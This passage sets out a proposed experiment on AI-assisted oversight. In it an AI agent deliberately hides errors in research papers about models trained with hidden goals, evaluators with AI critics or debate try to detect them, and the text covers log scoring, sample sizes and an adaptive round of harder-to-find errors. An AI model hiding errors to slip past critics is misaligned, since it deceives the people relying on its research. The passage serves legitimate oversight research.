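Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. To test the final assessment as well as the individual papers, the organisers need to know the right answer. They could train small models, giving half of them a hidden goal, and have AI researchers write ten papers about each.

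The first team would leave some sets of papers unchanged and alter the others in one of three ways:

- **An error in one paper**, such as an analysis that drops the failed runs.
- **A shared error**, such as a faulty honesty test that all ten papers use.
- **An error in the summary**, which treats related results as independent although every paper is correct.

Each evaluator would read a set of papers and estimate the probability that the model has a hidden goal. Some would work alone, some with a critic from the same model family as the AI researchers, some with a critic from another family, and some after a debate. All would have the same number of hours, and none would know which sets the first team had altered. They would also list the errors they found, so the organisers could count missed errors and false alarms separately.

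The scoring has to penalize overconfidence. Suppose a hidden goal was really there, and one person gave it a 0.02% chance while another gave it 2.5%. The usual squared error hardly distinguishes between them, because both score close to the worst possible value of 1. A logarithmic score, −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the truth, gives them penalties of about 8.5 and 3.7.

If unaided evaluators find 40% of the shared errors and assisted ones find 70%, each group would need about 42 sets of papers with a shared error for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Different groups could read the same sets, which would reduce the total number needed.

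In a second round, the first team would see which errors the critics had caught and try to plant ones that are harder to find. If the critics then found a much smaller share, that would suggest the first result depended on the team not yet having adapted to them. The organisers should also have outside experts search some of the unaltered papers without a time limit, because the AI researchers will have made mistakes of their own.
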